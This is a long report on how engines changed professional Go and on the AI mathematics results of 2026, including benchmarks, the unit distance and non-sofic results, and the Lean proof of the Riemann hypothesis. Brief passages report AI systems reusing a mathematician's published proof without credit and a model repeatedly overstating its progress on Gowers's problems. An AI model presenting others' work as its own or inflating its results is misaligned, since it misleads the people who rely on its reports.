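Researchers and players disagree about whether engines have narrowed the gap between professionals. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, examined 749,190 moves and found that weaker players gained more at the margin than stronger ones, and younger players more than older ones. But in the same team's later study of corner sequences, the strongest tenth of players adopted the engines' ideas more than the weakest tenth. Lee says the gap has widened because the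 best players make better use of AI, according to 서울신문's *‘알파고 대국’ 10주년 맞은 이세돌* (2026).

These findings may be compatible. Weaker professionals made more opening mistakes, which are easy to correct with an engine. Once everyone opens well, the middle game decides the result. Players can't prepare for it, so the strongest players' judgment matters more.

### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo played three games against KataGo in Seoul. A publisher of mathematics workbooks and a business newspaper sponsored the match (정, 2026, *알파고 이후 10년, 다시 만나는 인공지능과 인간*). He started each game with two stones on the board, an advantage of about 18 points. He had five hours to think, and KataGo had 20 seconds a move. He lost the first game after an odd third move upset his preparation, then won the next two, the last by 11.5 points.

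Morse discussed Shin Jin-seo's handicap match against KataGo with Lantz in *go lives*. Morse considers the result astonishing, since professionals lose about 90 percent of their fast online games against a comparable engine with the same handicap. However, the organisers had turned down some of the settings that make KataGo aggressive in handicap games. Memory also helped Shin in the second game, when KataGo played into a very complicated corner sequence that he had already learned from KataGo.

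Morse thinks that Shin Jin-seo calculated better than KataGo in all three games, and that KataGo's main advantage was in judging which of two good positions was better. If so, Go counts against the expectation that mathematicians will keep the work of judgment while machines do the technical part.

### Earning a living from Go

The top of the profession still pays well. Shin Jin-seo's prize money in 2023 was about 1.48 billion won (a little over $1 million), which beat the record of about 1.4 billion that Lee set in 2014. Korean prices rose by more than that over the same period, so the best player's income has at most roughly held its value. Choi and colleagues put the prize money of leading professionals at more than $100,000 a year, but many of the 1,714 players in their data, which cover 19 years, would have earned far less.

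Professional Go players play at least as much as they did before AlphaGo. Beheim's database has about 2,350 games a year for 1992 to 2015 and 3,500 a year for 2016 to 2024, although some of the increase may come from better record-keeping.

Go has declined most clearly in Japan, where the decline started long before AlphaGo. In the Japan Productivity Center's leisure surveys, the number of Go players fell from around ten million in the early 1980s to two or three million in 2015, and has fallen further since. The newspapers that sponsor the main Japanese titles have been losing circulation since the late 1990s. In 2023 the Mainichi newspaper and the Japanese Go association cut the winner's prize for the Honinbo, the oldest title, from 28 million yen to 8.5 million, and shortened the match from seven games to five.

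Myongji University in South Korea founded the world's first department of Go studies in 1997 and stopped admitting students to it in 2025, during a financial restructuring. Falling interest in Go among young people probably mattered more than engines did, though a young player deciding whether to spend years in training may well consider both.

In China, games between professionals and Tencent's engine FineArt draw good online audiences, according to Morse. Spectators seem to want at least one human player. The Korean commentator Park Jeong-sang says that fans do not enjoy games between two engines, because these games are too complex to follow and too free of mistakes to be exciting.

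### Go compared with chess

Machines became unbeatable at both chess and Go and changed how people play the openings. Players at every level learned from them, while organisers kept them out of tournaments. Yet the two games fared differently, which suggests that stronger machines alone don't decide what happens to a profession. Chess had a worldwide boom in 2020, helped by streaming, a television series and large commercial playing sites. Go had a burst of publicity in 2016, which Beheim considers a boon, but the number of players in Japan kept falling. Go depends heavily on sponsorship from newspapers, companies and associations in three countries, and those sponsors have their own problems.

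Anyone who argues from chess alone that mathematicians will be fine therefore assumes that mathematics has patrons and an audience like those of chess. But the patrons of mathematics are mostly universities and governments, which are more like Go's sponsors. They can cut a budget for reasons unrelated to whether machines have surpassed people, as the Mainichi did.

Chess has no real counterpart to Lee Sedol. Kasparov kept playing for almost eight years after he lost to Deep Blue, and was still ranked first when he retired. Lee retired less than four years after he lost to AlphaGo, because he had seen his work as discovering new things about Go. Many research mathematicians would also describe their work as discovery. Shin Jin-seo, who is 17 years younger than Lee, grew up expecting to learn from a program stronger than he was, and he doesn't seem to mind.

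## Whether AI can do all of a mathematician's research or only answer stated questions

Tsimerman expects machines to propose conjectures and definitions as well as proofs, while Deng and Braverman expect conjectures and definitions to remain people's work. AI has surpassed people at answering many questions that people had already stated. It is harder to establish whether AI can also choose the questions and build theories, partly because nobody has a good test for either.

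### What a proof checker rewards

A Go program that trains by self-play gets a win or a loss as feedback after every game. Its opponent is a copy of itself, so the games get harder as fast as it improves, and its programmers only have to supply the rules.

Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but mathematics has no opponent to play against, so someone has to supply statements to prove. AlphaProof practised on problems that people had written and another program had translated into Lean. A program could invent its own statements, but most of them would be worthless, and Lean would accept a correct proof that 48,611 × 7 = 340,277 just as it would a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis. To get better at asking questions the way AlphaZero got better at Go, a program would need a score for how interesting a question is, and the rules of mathematics don't provide one. *From Solvers to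 Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a successful check does not establish that a result is new, and lists the generation of conjectures and concepts among five priorities for the field.

A program could score a new idea by how much follows from it. In *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, Gangloff (2026) imagines a program that proposes definitions, measures how many theorems each one leads to, and keeps the fruitful ones. He thinks this solves the easier half of the problem. Existing search programs look for objects of a kind that the problem already names, such as a set or a sequence. When Alan Turing defined computation in 1936, he had no list of rival definitions to score, and he first had to see that a human clerk following a rulebook could be treated as a mathematical object.

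It can also take decades to see how fruitful a mathematical idea is, whereas a Go program gets the result of a game within minutes. In the late 1950s Andrei Kolmogorov and Yakov Sinai borrowed the idea of entropy from physics to tell certain abstract systems apart, and according to Gangloff it was still producing new results in 2010.

### Sorting the results of 2026

The AI results of 2026 fall into a few kinds, though some belong in more than one.

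| Kind of result | Examples |
|---|---|
| Example or counterexample | Jacobian conjecture, unit distance conjecture, first non-sofic group |
| Known technique in a new place | Unit distance conjecture, Navier–Stokes breakdown without a force |
| Possibly a new method | Erdős problem 1196, October's result on the zeros of the zeta function |
| Formalization of an existing proof | Fermat's Last Theorem, classification of finite simple groups |
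| Too early to classify | Riemann hypothesis |

Erdős problem 1196 concerns sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Specialists had always begun by restating it in terms of probability. In April, Liam Price, who has no formal training in mathematics, got ChatGPT to solve it, and the solution worked directly with the whole numbers. According to Tao, the solution implicitly linked the numbers to probability in a new way. Castelvecchi reports that the Stanford mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman compared it to a chess opening that people had missed because of "human aesthetics and convention". Litt, who was unimpressed by most AI results at the time, called it "reasonably interesting".

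OpenAI's result in October was much bigger. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the important zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2, and OpenAI's 199-page paper proved that none has real part above 7/8. The number of primes below x therefore differs from its predicted value by at most roughly x^(7/8). The full hypothesis would give roughly x^(1/2). Nobody had previously excluded zeros from any strip of fixed width. The number theorist Frank Calegari, quoted in *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), called it a result that "no one ever imagined" anyone would prove without proving the hypothesis itself. Another reader quoted there described its originality as "nothing much". Both may be right. The paper contains a new sieve, a tool for filtering whole numbers, but it describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

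OpenAI's October release showed that AI can do more than find examples and counterexamples, which made up nearly all of the most famous AI results in the summer. Leech and colleagues count only 78 of the release's 372 problems, or 21 percent, as counterexamples. Most of the others are general proofs.

### How the unit distance conjecture fell

The number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points on a flat sheet depends on how the points are arranged. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid with unit spacing gives almost 2n. A finer grid gives more. If neighbouring points are a fifth of a unit apart, every point far from the edge has twelve others at distance one. Four are five steps away along a row or column, and the other eight are three steps away in one direction and four in the other, because 3² + 4² = 5².

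To get many pairs, one therefore needs a length that occurs in many directions on the grid, so its square must be a sum of two squares in many ways. Mathematicians find such squared lengths with the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Some ordinary primes split into two factors there, such as 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Each such prime gives a choice between its two factors, so multiplying the squared length by a new one doubles the number of directions. A squared length of 5 occurs in 8 directions, and 5 × 13 = 65 occurs in 16.

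Each new prime is larger than the last, so the grid has to grow to hold the longer length. The number of neighbours per point grows without limit, but more slowly than any fixed power of n. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

OpenAI's model replaced the Gaussian integers with a sequence of larger and larger number systems, in which a single small prime can split into as many factors as needed. The directions still double with each new pair of factors, but the primes no longer have to grow. Each number in these systems has many coordinates but also corresponds to a point in the plane, and those points form the arrangement. Roughly, each doubling now multiplies the number of points by a fixed number C. After k doublings there are about Cᵏ points with about 2ᵏ neighbours each, and 2ᵏ is a fixed power of Cᵏ. The number of unit distances among n points therefore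 grows like n^(1+δ) for some fixed δ above zero, which contradicts the conjecture.

The argument works only if such number systems exist and do not become too spread out. Number theorists had known how to obtain them since the 1960s, and the new step was to use them on a question about dots on a sheet of paper. Most people who worked on the question were trying to prove the conjecture, and few of them knew this part of number theory. In their essay on Schneier on Security, Schneier and Rafi count choosing the right direction and seeing an unexpected connection as forms of creativity, even though no new theory was necessary.

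### The first non-sofic group

A group is a collection of moves that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a cube. An infinite group is *sofic* if shuffles of finite sets can imitate any finite part of it as closely as we like. Many theorems hold for every sofic group, and for more than twenty years nobody knew whether non-sofic groups existed. In August 2026 OpenAI published the first example.

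OpenAI's example closed a gap between two papers by Gábor Kun and Andreas Thom, from 2016 and 2019. They quickly wrote another paper that simplified the construction and built on it. Thom called the model's problem solving very clever, but told a reporter that the new concepts had emerged when people engaged with the proof: "So it's not yet the AI that does it" (The Washington Post, *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken*).

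This is the most direct testimony about theory building from a specialist whose own problem AI had solved. But it describes a single case, in which people had spent years on the question before AI answered it. It does not show what a model would have done if given the finished proof and asked to find the concepts.

### Gowers on search and judgment

A few days after that release, Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, tried to explain why large language models (LLMs) had produced so many examples and counterexamples. He doubts that the logical form of a statement is the reason, because almost any theorem can be rewritten as a claim that something exists, and mathematicians look for intermediate objects and statements in nearly every proof.

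He suspects that the models owe their success to two obvious strengths, their wide knowledge of mathematics and the speed that lets them make many failed attempts. These help with problems that can be solved by trying many fairly standard ideas until one works. Experts' reactions to AI solutions often fit this guess. They were amazed at first, then realized that a suitable specialist with the right small hint could have found the solution quite easily.

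People can try fewer approaches than computers can, so they have to judge early which ones are worth following. Gowers calls this having a "nose". He pictures a search as a tree that branches at every decision, and he expects people to keep an advantage longest where the tree is so deep and bushy that even a computer has to skip most of it. When he discussed open problems with ChatGPT 5.6 Pro, it kept suggesting approaches that looked promising until he thought about them carefully. It also repeatedly claimed to have reduced his question to a narrower one, which became less encouraging with repetition.

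The models may have had little chance to learn which ideas to abandon. Published proofs leave out the false starts, so a program trained on them gets few examples of mathematicians giving up on bad ideas. A program that can search quickly also has less need to be selective. Gowers suggests that a company could penalize dead ends in training instead of rewarding only solutions.

He expects the models to develop a nose quite soon. He would be convinced by a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap set problem, which asks how many points one can choose in a certain finite space with no three in a line. That solution used a method completely different from anything he had thought of trying, and other mathematicians quickly found more uses for it. He admits that such a case would be hard to recognize, because an idea that looks original may be in the model's training data.

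### First Proof

The best controlled evidence comes from First Proof, a project by the mathematicians Mohammed Abouzaid, Nikhil Srivastava, Rachel Ward and Lauren Williams. It collects research problems that the contributors have solved but not published, so no model can have read the answers. The first batch, in February 2026, was informal, with companies running their own models. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* acknowledges that for some problems, people selected the best of a few attempts to present.

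In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran every test themselves. They chose ten problems from ten areas of mathematics, each with a known proof of at most eight pages. The contributors first tried the problems on several leading models for up to 30 minutes, and none was solved. Four systems then had 24 hours without human help. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the other three were harnesses, programs that call a model many times and check its work. About 30 specialists judged the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written them.

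Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution, defined as essentially flawless or needing only minor corrections. The cost per problem ranged from $8 to $951, depending on the system. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro attempted all ten for $117, while the most expensive harness cost $4,799.

A problem's difficulty for mathematicians was a poor predictor of whether an AI system could solve it. No system made substantial progress on a geometry problem that Larry Guth of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had solved in about two weeks, spending a third of his time on it. But one system solved a problem about randomly disturbed equations that had taken three specialists four to five weeks, using a new approach that impressed the referees.

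The systems did best when a problem resembled published work. Richard Schwartz of Brown University adapted a question from his recent theorem about paper Möbius bands, and wrote that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution unlike his own. Three systems solved it by translating his published proof into the new setting. Some kept his labels and terminology without crediting him for the argument, which the organizers said would count as plagiarism in a human submission.

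A third batch followed in October. It tested five systems and involved proofs of up to 12 pages. Referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, with a wrong answer scoring lower than no answer, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as correct. The page for First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists the systems and their base models.

| System | Main model | Correct out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, with others | 9 |
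| GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

At least one system solved each problem. GPT-6 Astra alone cost $36 to run on the whole set, and ProofCouncil cost $1,888, according to First Proof (2026). Both solved two more problems than they had in June, at lower cost. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) notes that Siege declined to answer five of the ten, so it was right on three of the five it attempted. A difference of one or two problems between systems means little because each batch has only ten problems and the set changes each time, but the improvement is consistent with the year's other results.

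According to *First Proof* (2026), which introduced the first batch, the First Proof project tests the last and best-specified stage of research, when the question and the framework are already in place. In June the organizers wrote that finding good conjectures, definitions and frameworks was at least as important as proving things, and that they had no concrete proposal for testing it. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) uses conjectures chosen at random from recent papers. This avoids judging AI by its best results, but people still posed the questions. Nobody seems to have published a score for how well AI poses problems or builds theories.

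### Sarnak's AlphaZero Test

Peter Sarnak has proposed an experiment that comes closer to theory building. A prover would get "no access to any outside data or theory" and would have to determine whether the Ramanujan conjecture is true. Sarnak calls this the AlphaZero Test, because AlphaZero started with only the rules of the game. He first described it in a lecture in Bangalore in January 2025, then in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* in 2026.

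Ramanujan stated the conjecture in 1916 in terms that a patient schoolchild could check. Multiply out the infinite product

q(1 − q)²⁴(1 − q²)²⁴(1 − q³)²⁴… = q − 24q² + 252q³ − 1472q⁴ + 4830q⁵ − …

and look at the number in front of qᵖ for each prime p. Ramanujan guessed that, ignoring its sign, it is never larger than 2p^(11/2). For p = 2 the number is 24 and the limit is about 90. For p = 3 they are 252 and about 842.

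This statement has no apparent connection to geometry, but Pierre Deligne's proof, published in 1974, depended on an elaborate geometric theory that Alexander Grothendieck and his collaborators had built over many years. Sarnak expects a prover to fail the test, and to fail in the same way on most theorems whose proofs depend on such theories. He expects AI to produce "the elementary statistical derivatives of the theories", much as the engine Stockfish extended human chess knowledge. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* classifies OpenAI's September proof about Navier–Stokes as this kind of extension of existing knowledge.

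A prover could pass the test in two ways. It might invent something like Grothendieck's geometry, which would be overwhelming evidence that machines can build theories. Or it might find an enormous elementary proof that uses no recognizable theory. That would suggest that theories are less necessary for proving theorems than mathematicians believe, though mathematicians might still need them to understand the result.

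Failure would show much less. It would show that AI depends on theories people have already built, but not that it can't add the next one. Deligne could not have passed either, since he relied on decades of other people's work, and nobody expects a mathematician to start without books. Universities and companies can give a machine all the existing literature, so a machine that failed could still surpass people at research.

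The test would also be hard to run on the language models that produced the 2026 results, because they learned their mathematics from the literature that Sarnak would withhold. Gowers suggests a milder experiment, in which researchers could partly shield weaker models from the literature, give them a carefully designed set of problems, and see which kinds they solve.

### What the companies leave out

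Most of the year's famous results come from companies that sell AI. Tao complains that companies announce successes but not failures, and often leave out the number of attempts, the amount of human help and the cost of computing.

In its October release, OpenAI presented results on 372 open problems and claimed full solutions for 63 percent of them, or roughly 234. Leech and colleagues report that the company had posed about 4,000 problems to its model, so the claimed solutions amount to about 6 percent of the problems posed. An earlier announcement had reported a success rate of 45 percent. By October 10 OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others. It published the prompts for only ten of the proofs.

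Six percent is still an extraordinary success rate for problems that specialists had failed to solve, with about three hours of computing on each. But nobody can tell from a list of successes how a model would do on a problem they choose themselves, and the hardest results took more effort. OpenAI says its theorem about zeta zeros did not come from the standard procedure.

The amount of human direction also varies. In July Dmitry Rybin, the founder of a start-up, asked ChatGPT to "do a breakthrough" on a hypothesis about flows in networks, and told it to keep going each time it failed, until it found a counterexample. He chose the problem but apparently contributed little mathematics.

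Anthropic published more about a result from August. An employee who had never trained in mathematics told an unreleased Claude model to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), the model generated more than 600 ideas, directed about sixty copies of itself and wrote some 31 million tokens (fragments of words). It failed to prove the hypothesis, but it proved that more than two-thirds of the zeros lie where the hypothesis predicts, up from the roughly 42 percent proved earlier. People then condensed the argument and checked it for gaps.

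An appendix to *More than two thirds of the zeta zeros are simple* (2026) describes how the search worked. Each agent pursued its own approach and had to test any proposed mechanism on functions similar to the zeta function for which the Riemann hypothesis is known to fail. An argument that worked equally well for those functions had to be wrong. Each agent also had to identify the first step it could not fully justify. These rules were designed to end bad lines of attack early, and they serve a similar purpose to the judgment that Gowers found lacking in his conversations with ChatGPT.

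The case is also relevant to whether AI can choose a research direction, because nobody told the model which partial result to aim for. But the share of zeros on the line was already a familiar measure of progress with a published record, so the model did not have to come up with the question.

### The state of the evidence on theory building

In May Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, told Castelvecchi that choosing problems was a judgment call and that people would make it "for a while". No study published since then has measured whether that is still true. People chose, or at least commissioned, the list of 4,000 problems for OpenAI's October release, and the famous problems had been open for decades.

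Gangloff went further than Sellke, arguing in August that current models might be unable in principle to invent a new kind of concept if all they do is recombine and search among existing moves. He acknowledges that this premise is a conjecture, based on the results AI had produced by then, nearly all of which were examples and constructions. The general proofs of October and November weakened much of that evidence, but he could still be right.

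If readers find a new theory in the millions of lines of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, it will be the first clear case of theory building by AI, and it may also satisfy Gowers's test. If they find only known methods in an unexpected combination, there will be more reason to think AI lacks originality, but less reason to think theorems need original theories. Mathematicians have long defended theory building partly because it was the way to solve the hardest problems. Even if machines can solve those problems without it, people will still have reason to build theories to understand the answers.

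## Whether people can learn from proofs that machines find

Someone has to understand the proof of the Riemann hypothesis to find out whether it contains a new theory. Levent Alpöge's release of November 20 gave readers little help, with comments in only one of its more than 175,000 Lean files (Jay, 2026, *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*). Its 17 million lines were probably more Lean than people had ever written (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Alpöge had worked on the problem with Claude for months, but said that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and he had yet to master some of the mathematics in the result.

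After the Lean community had confirmed the proof, Kevin Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). Grandmasters who studied AlphaZero had its moves but not the reasons for them. Number theorists had every logical step of the proof, with no indication of which steps mattered.

### What readers could make out

Bartosz Naskręcki, a mathematician, soon built an interactive atlas of the proof, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). It divides the argument into 14 components and three stages.

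The argument starts by giving each whole number n a weight Λ(n). If n is a power of a prime p, the weight is log p, and otherwise it is zero. For any number y, one then computes

G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y log y + (1 + γ)y,

where the sum runs over all n up to y, and γ is a constant of about 0.577. The last two terms remove the growth that the average rate of the primes predicts, so G(y) measures how far the actual primes depart from it. Each zero of the zeta function adds a wave to G(y), and if the zero has real part β, the wave's height grows like y^β. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, every wave grows like √y, and G(y) stays within about 0.046√y of a fixed number.

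The first stage of the proof shows that, for arbitrarily large values of Y, certain combinations of such sums rise barely above √y for every y between Y and Y^(3/2). The second stage shows that a zero with real part greater than 1/2 would push the sum above that bound somewhere in one of these ranges, so no such zero exists. The third stage uses the fact that zeros come in mirror-image pairs on either side of 1/2 to rule out zeros with real part less than 1/2.

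The second and third stages use well-understood methods, and the hard part is the ceiling. Alpöge traces the ceiling to a method that Sergei Stepanov used in the late 1960s on a simpler relative of the hypothesis. To show that an equation had few solutions, Stepanov built a polynomial with a repeated zero at every solution, as (x − 3)⁵ has a zero repeated five times at x = 3. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repetitions. If it is zero m times at each solution, there are at most d/m solutions, so a large m gives a strong bound.

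Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of being zero several times over. The new proof imitates this with a chain of theta lifts, standard operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift stands in for one more repetition of the zero, and Claude suggested using about √x lifts, where x is the length of the sum.

This sketch would give a specialist the plan, but not enough detail to check or reuse the proof. The details are hard to learn because they come from so many places, and few people, if any, know them all. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument drew on most of the number theory of the past fifty years, according to a summary in Torres (2026), *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

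### Two weeks of shortening and explaining

Volunteers first tried to shorten the code. They found that the final argument took up only 6.6 percent of it. The rest built the tools the argument needed, including established theories missing from Lean's library. Deleting everything the final theorems did not use would have removed at most about 8 percent of the code, and the trimmed version never compiled. Shortening the proof therefore meant finding better arguments for the same intermediate results.

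The rewrite that Luke Sernau and colleagues posted on November 25 has two editions. The compact one has about 76,000 lines, which Jay estimates is equivalent to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics. The readable one has about 300,000 lines, with extensive documentation and a reading guide, because the shortest proof is often not the easiest to follow. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine, but the new version takes an hour or two on a good desktop computer.

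Others produced prose accounts. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, posted a 164-page guide the day after the release, a 265-page version a day later, and then a 45-page outline of the shortened proof. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University produced a 73-page account.

| Work | Date | Length | What AI did | Steps taken on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubinstein's guide | November 21–22 | 265 pages | Claude, Codex and Gemini wrote it at Rubinstein's direction | Thirteen hypotheses |
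| Adriazola's account | By November 30 | 73 pages | Claude drafted it at Adriazola's direction | Some, which the text identifies |
| Readable Lean edition | November 25 | About 300,000 lines | Claude rewrote the proof with Sernau and colleagues | None |
| Compact Lean edition | November 25 | About 76,000 lines | The same | None |

The only versions of the proof without gaps are in code. Rubinstein calls the guide a working draft and an aid to studying the proof. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound for a weighted sum over prime powers. It then reduces that inequality to thirteen statements in classical language but proves none of them outright. So far, the guide explains why the theorem would follow from the hard part and works through the simplest case of the construction in full.

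The Lean check does not cover these prose accounts. A program's explanation may differ from the proof, and readers cannot easily notice this when the proof is too long to read. Torres describes one case, in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean code accompanying OpenAI's September proof about Navier–Stokes does not correspond to the written argument. Adriazola's list of what the account relies on without verification is therefore one of its most useful features.

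The maps of the proof need similar caution. Naskręcki's atlas links 107 statements to the code, but the five final theorems depend on nearly 1.5 million. Another map, *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, covers every file and colours each by area of mathematics. A program guessed those areas, and its guesses match a language model's classifications only about half the time.

AI also helped with the checking. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports checks run with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which Rubinstein also used. This does not weaken the result, because the independent checkers are ordinary programs that give the same answer whoever runs them. But it means people did little of the routine work at any stage. They chose what to ask for, read the output and reported its shortcomings.

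### A proof by a human that readers also needed help with

On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a rival 940-page proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Vakil had planned to wait another year before posting it, and Brian Conrad had already been reading it for months. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models.

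Around ninety people and their coding agents then translated Masullo's draft into Lean. According to McBurnett, they found 293 statements that were false as printed. Those errors alone might not have been fatal, since De Toffoli and Duede point out that ordinary proofs often contain small mistakes. But the group also showed that the whole argument depended on one step that was equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, so the proof assumed what it was meant to prove.

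This case is evidence that AI can help people read proofs. Masullo wrote the draft for people, in the usual form, and an expert spent months on it, but a crowd using AI agents found the gap within ten days. However, finding a flaw in an argument is easier to test than explaining a correct one, because anyone can confirm a flaw once somebody points to it.

### The Jacobian counterexample

The July counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture had the opposite problem. Anyone could read it, and it still explained very little.

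The conjecture concerns polynomial maps such as (x, y) → (x + y², y), which turns one pair of numbers into another. The map (x, y) → (x − y², y) undoes it. A map's Jacobian determinant, computed from the derivatives of its formulas, measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space near each point. In this example, the determinant is 1 everywhere. According to the conjecture, if a polynomial map's determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, some polynomial map undoes it.

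Checking a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture takes two calculations. One shows that the determinant is a nonzero constant, and the other shows that the map sends two different points to the same place, so no other map can undo it. A good student with a computer algebra program could do both in minutes. The student would then know that the conjecture is false, but not how anyone found the formulas or whether the conjecture still holds for two variables.

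Tao tried to supply some of this explanation by working through the counterexample, drawing partly on ideas from a different AI than the one that found it. So a leading mathematician did learn from a machine's discovery.

In November Tao ranked three results announced on the same day by how well mathematicians had digested them. The first, on the Euler equations for a fluid without friction, had a human-readable proof. The Navier–Stokes result had a readable but incomplete proof, and the Riemann hypothesis had only a Lean proof. The Jacobian counterexample does not fit neatly on this scale, because it was perfectly readable from the first day but hardly digested. Shortening machine proofs will help readers, but some very short ones will still need explaining.

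### How well AI explains mathematics

Melanie Matchett Wood, a Harvard mathematician, helped prepare a human-written version of OpenAI's unit distance proof. She told The Washington Post that the best models overexplain the easy parts of an argument and hurry through the hard ones. In her view, they are "not quite able to understand what the difficult parts of the argument are". Tao made almost the same complaint in his August essay, calling AI's record on exposition "decidedly mixed".

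Two experienced mathematicians describe the same fault, which is decent evidence, but it dates from the summer, and companies have released stronger models since. McBurnett is more optimistic and takes the work after the Riemann proof as a sign that AI is becoming good at digestion too. That work was fast, but McBurnett, who had checked all of OpenAI's October Lean files for consistency, admits to not having understood any of them. Number theorists are best placed to judge the new accounts, but they have hardly had time to read them.

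AI does better at explaining older material. Dunn (2026), *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn*, is an interactive introduction for general readers that Claude Fable 5.2 wrote at the request of a Yale researcher. It starts with a sum that readers could do by hand, then switches primes on one at a time to show why a sum over all whole numbers equals a product over the primes. The pacing is good, but Claude had excellent explanations to follow, because Leonhard Euler discovered this fact in the eighteenth century and teachers have been refining how they explain it ever since. Only one of the eight chapters is about the new proof.

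A fair test would give some specialists an AI's account of a new theorem and others a colleague's account, then compare how soon each group could use the ideas, but nobody seems to have run one.

### How AI proofs differ from Euclid's

A study of AI proofs of Euclid's propositions offers a possible reason for the complaints. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to prove all 465 propositions in the *Elements* in order, without showing them Euclid's proofs. Each proof could cite only Euclid's starting assumptions, his definitions and earlier propositions. The researchers ran Claude Opus 4.6 three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each, then compared the results cited in each proof with those cited in Thomas Heath's standard English translation.

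The overlap between two lists of cited results is the number of items on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If Euclid cites four results and a model cites six, and three are on both lists, the overlap is 3/7, or about 0.43. The average overlap between two AI proofs of the same proposition was about 0.68, compared with about 0.37 between an AI proof and Euclid's.

The difference was mostly in what the models cited. About 40 percent of their citations were to definitions and starting assumptions, compared with 13 percent of Euclid's. When they cited earlier propositions, they tended to choose ones from further back. About half of their extra citations were to results that Euclid's proof already relied on indirectly. The researchers call this "building from the ground up". The models often rebuilt part of the argument behind a known theorem, where a person would usually just cite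 the theorem.

The AI proofs were also longer than Euclid's, which average 314 words in translation. The models' averages ranged from 375 words for GPT-6 Astra to 702 for Fable 5.1. Opus more often found a different route when Euclid's proof was longer. It did so for about 10 percent of the propositions with the shortest human proofs and 69 percent of those with the longest.

This style suits a checker but can tire a reader. An experienced reader who sees a well-known theorem cited knows which idea is being used and can skip the details. If the proof goes back to the definitions instead, she has to reconstruct the idea, which is much like Wood's experience.

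The study has limits as evidence about modern research. Some of the gap comes from citation habits, because Euclid rarely mentions his definitions when he uses them, while the models were told to record everything they used. The study also had only one human text for comparison. Two people writing their own versions of the *Elements* might differ from each other as much as the models differ from Euclid, so nobody can tell how much of the difference is between people and machines. Fable 5.1 took a different route from Euclid on 34 propositions and GPT-6 Astra on 161, so the newer models are not simply moving towards or away from human style.

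Li and colleagues summarize earlier studies, which found that AI proofs are wordy, focus too much on local details and rely more on calculation than on geometric or structural insight. Companies could probably change some of this by training models to write for human readers.

### What would count as having learned

Tao's proposed rule for publication suggests one test of whether people can learn from a machine's proof, which is whether an expert can give a clear talk about it. Within about two weeks of the release of the Riemann proof, Jack Thorne, a number theorist at Cambridge, spoke about it to a packed lecture theatre, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. The turnout shows how much people want an explanation, but whether they got one depends on what they could do with it afterwards.

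A stricter test is whether people use the ideas to prove something new. Kun and Thom did so in a follow-up paper within weeks of AI's non-sofic group. Within ten days of the Riemann proof, the AI company Axiom applied the proof's method to the "extended" Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about the zeta functions of other number systems. Axiom's proof takes three published theorems as given. This extension is weaker evidence of human learning than Kun and Thom's paper, because AI could have produced it without any person understanding the original proof better.

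The slowest test is inclusion in textbooks. Scott Aaronson expects it to take years to distil the ideas of the Riemann proof, and textbooks usually come later. According to Forshaw, Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, said in early December that the prize rules dated from before AI and that the institute had not settled its view.

By these tests, people can learn from proofs that machines find, most clearly when the answer was close to something specialists already knew. It is too early to say whether they can learn from the Riemann proof, although two weeks of work turned an unreadable archive into something a determined number theorist could begin to study.

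### Explaining better or wanting to know

People might be needed for this work because they explain better than machines, or because they are the ones who want the explanation. Wood's criticism of AI exposition gives some support to the first reason, as does Thom's remark that people, not the AI, drew the new concepts from the non-sofic proof.

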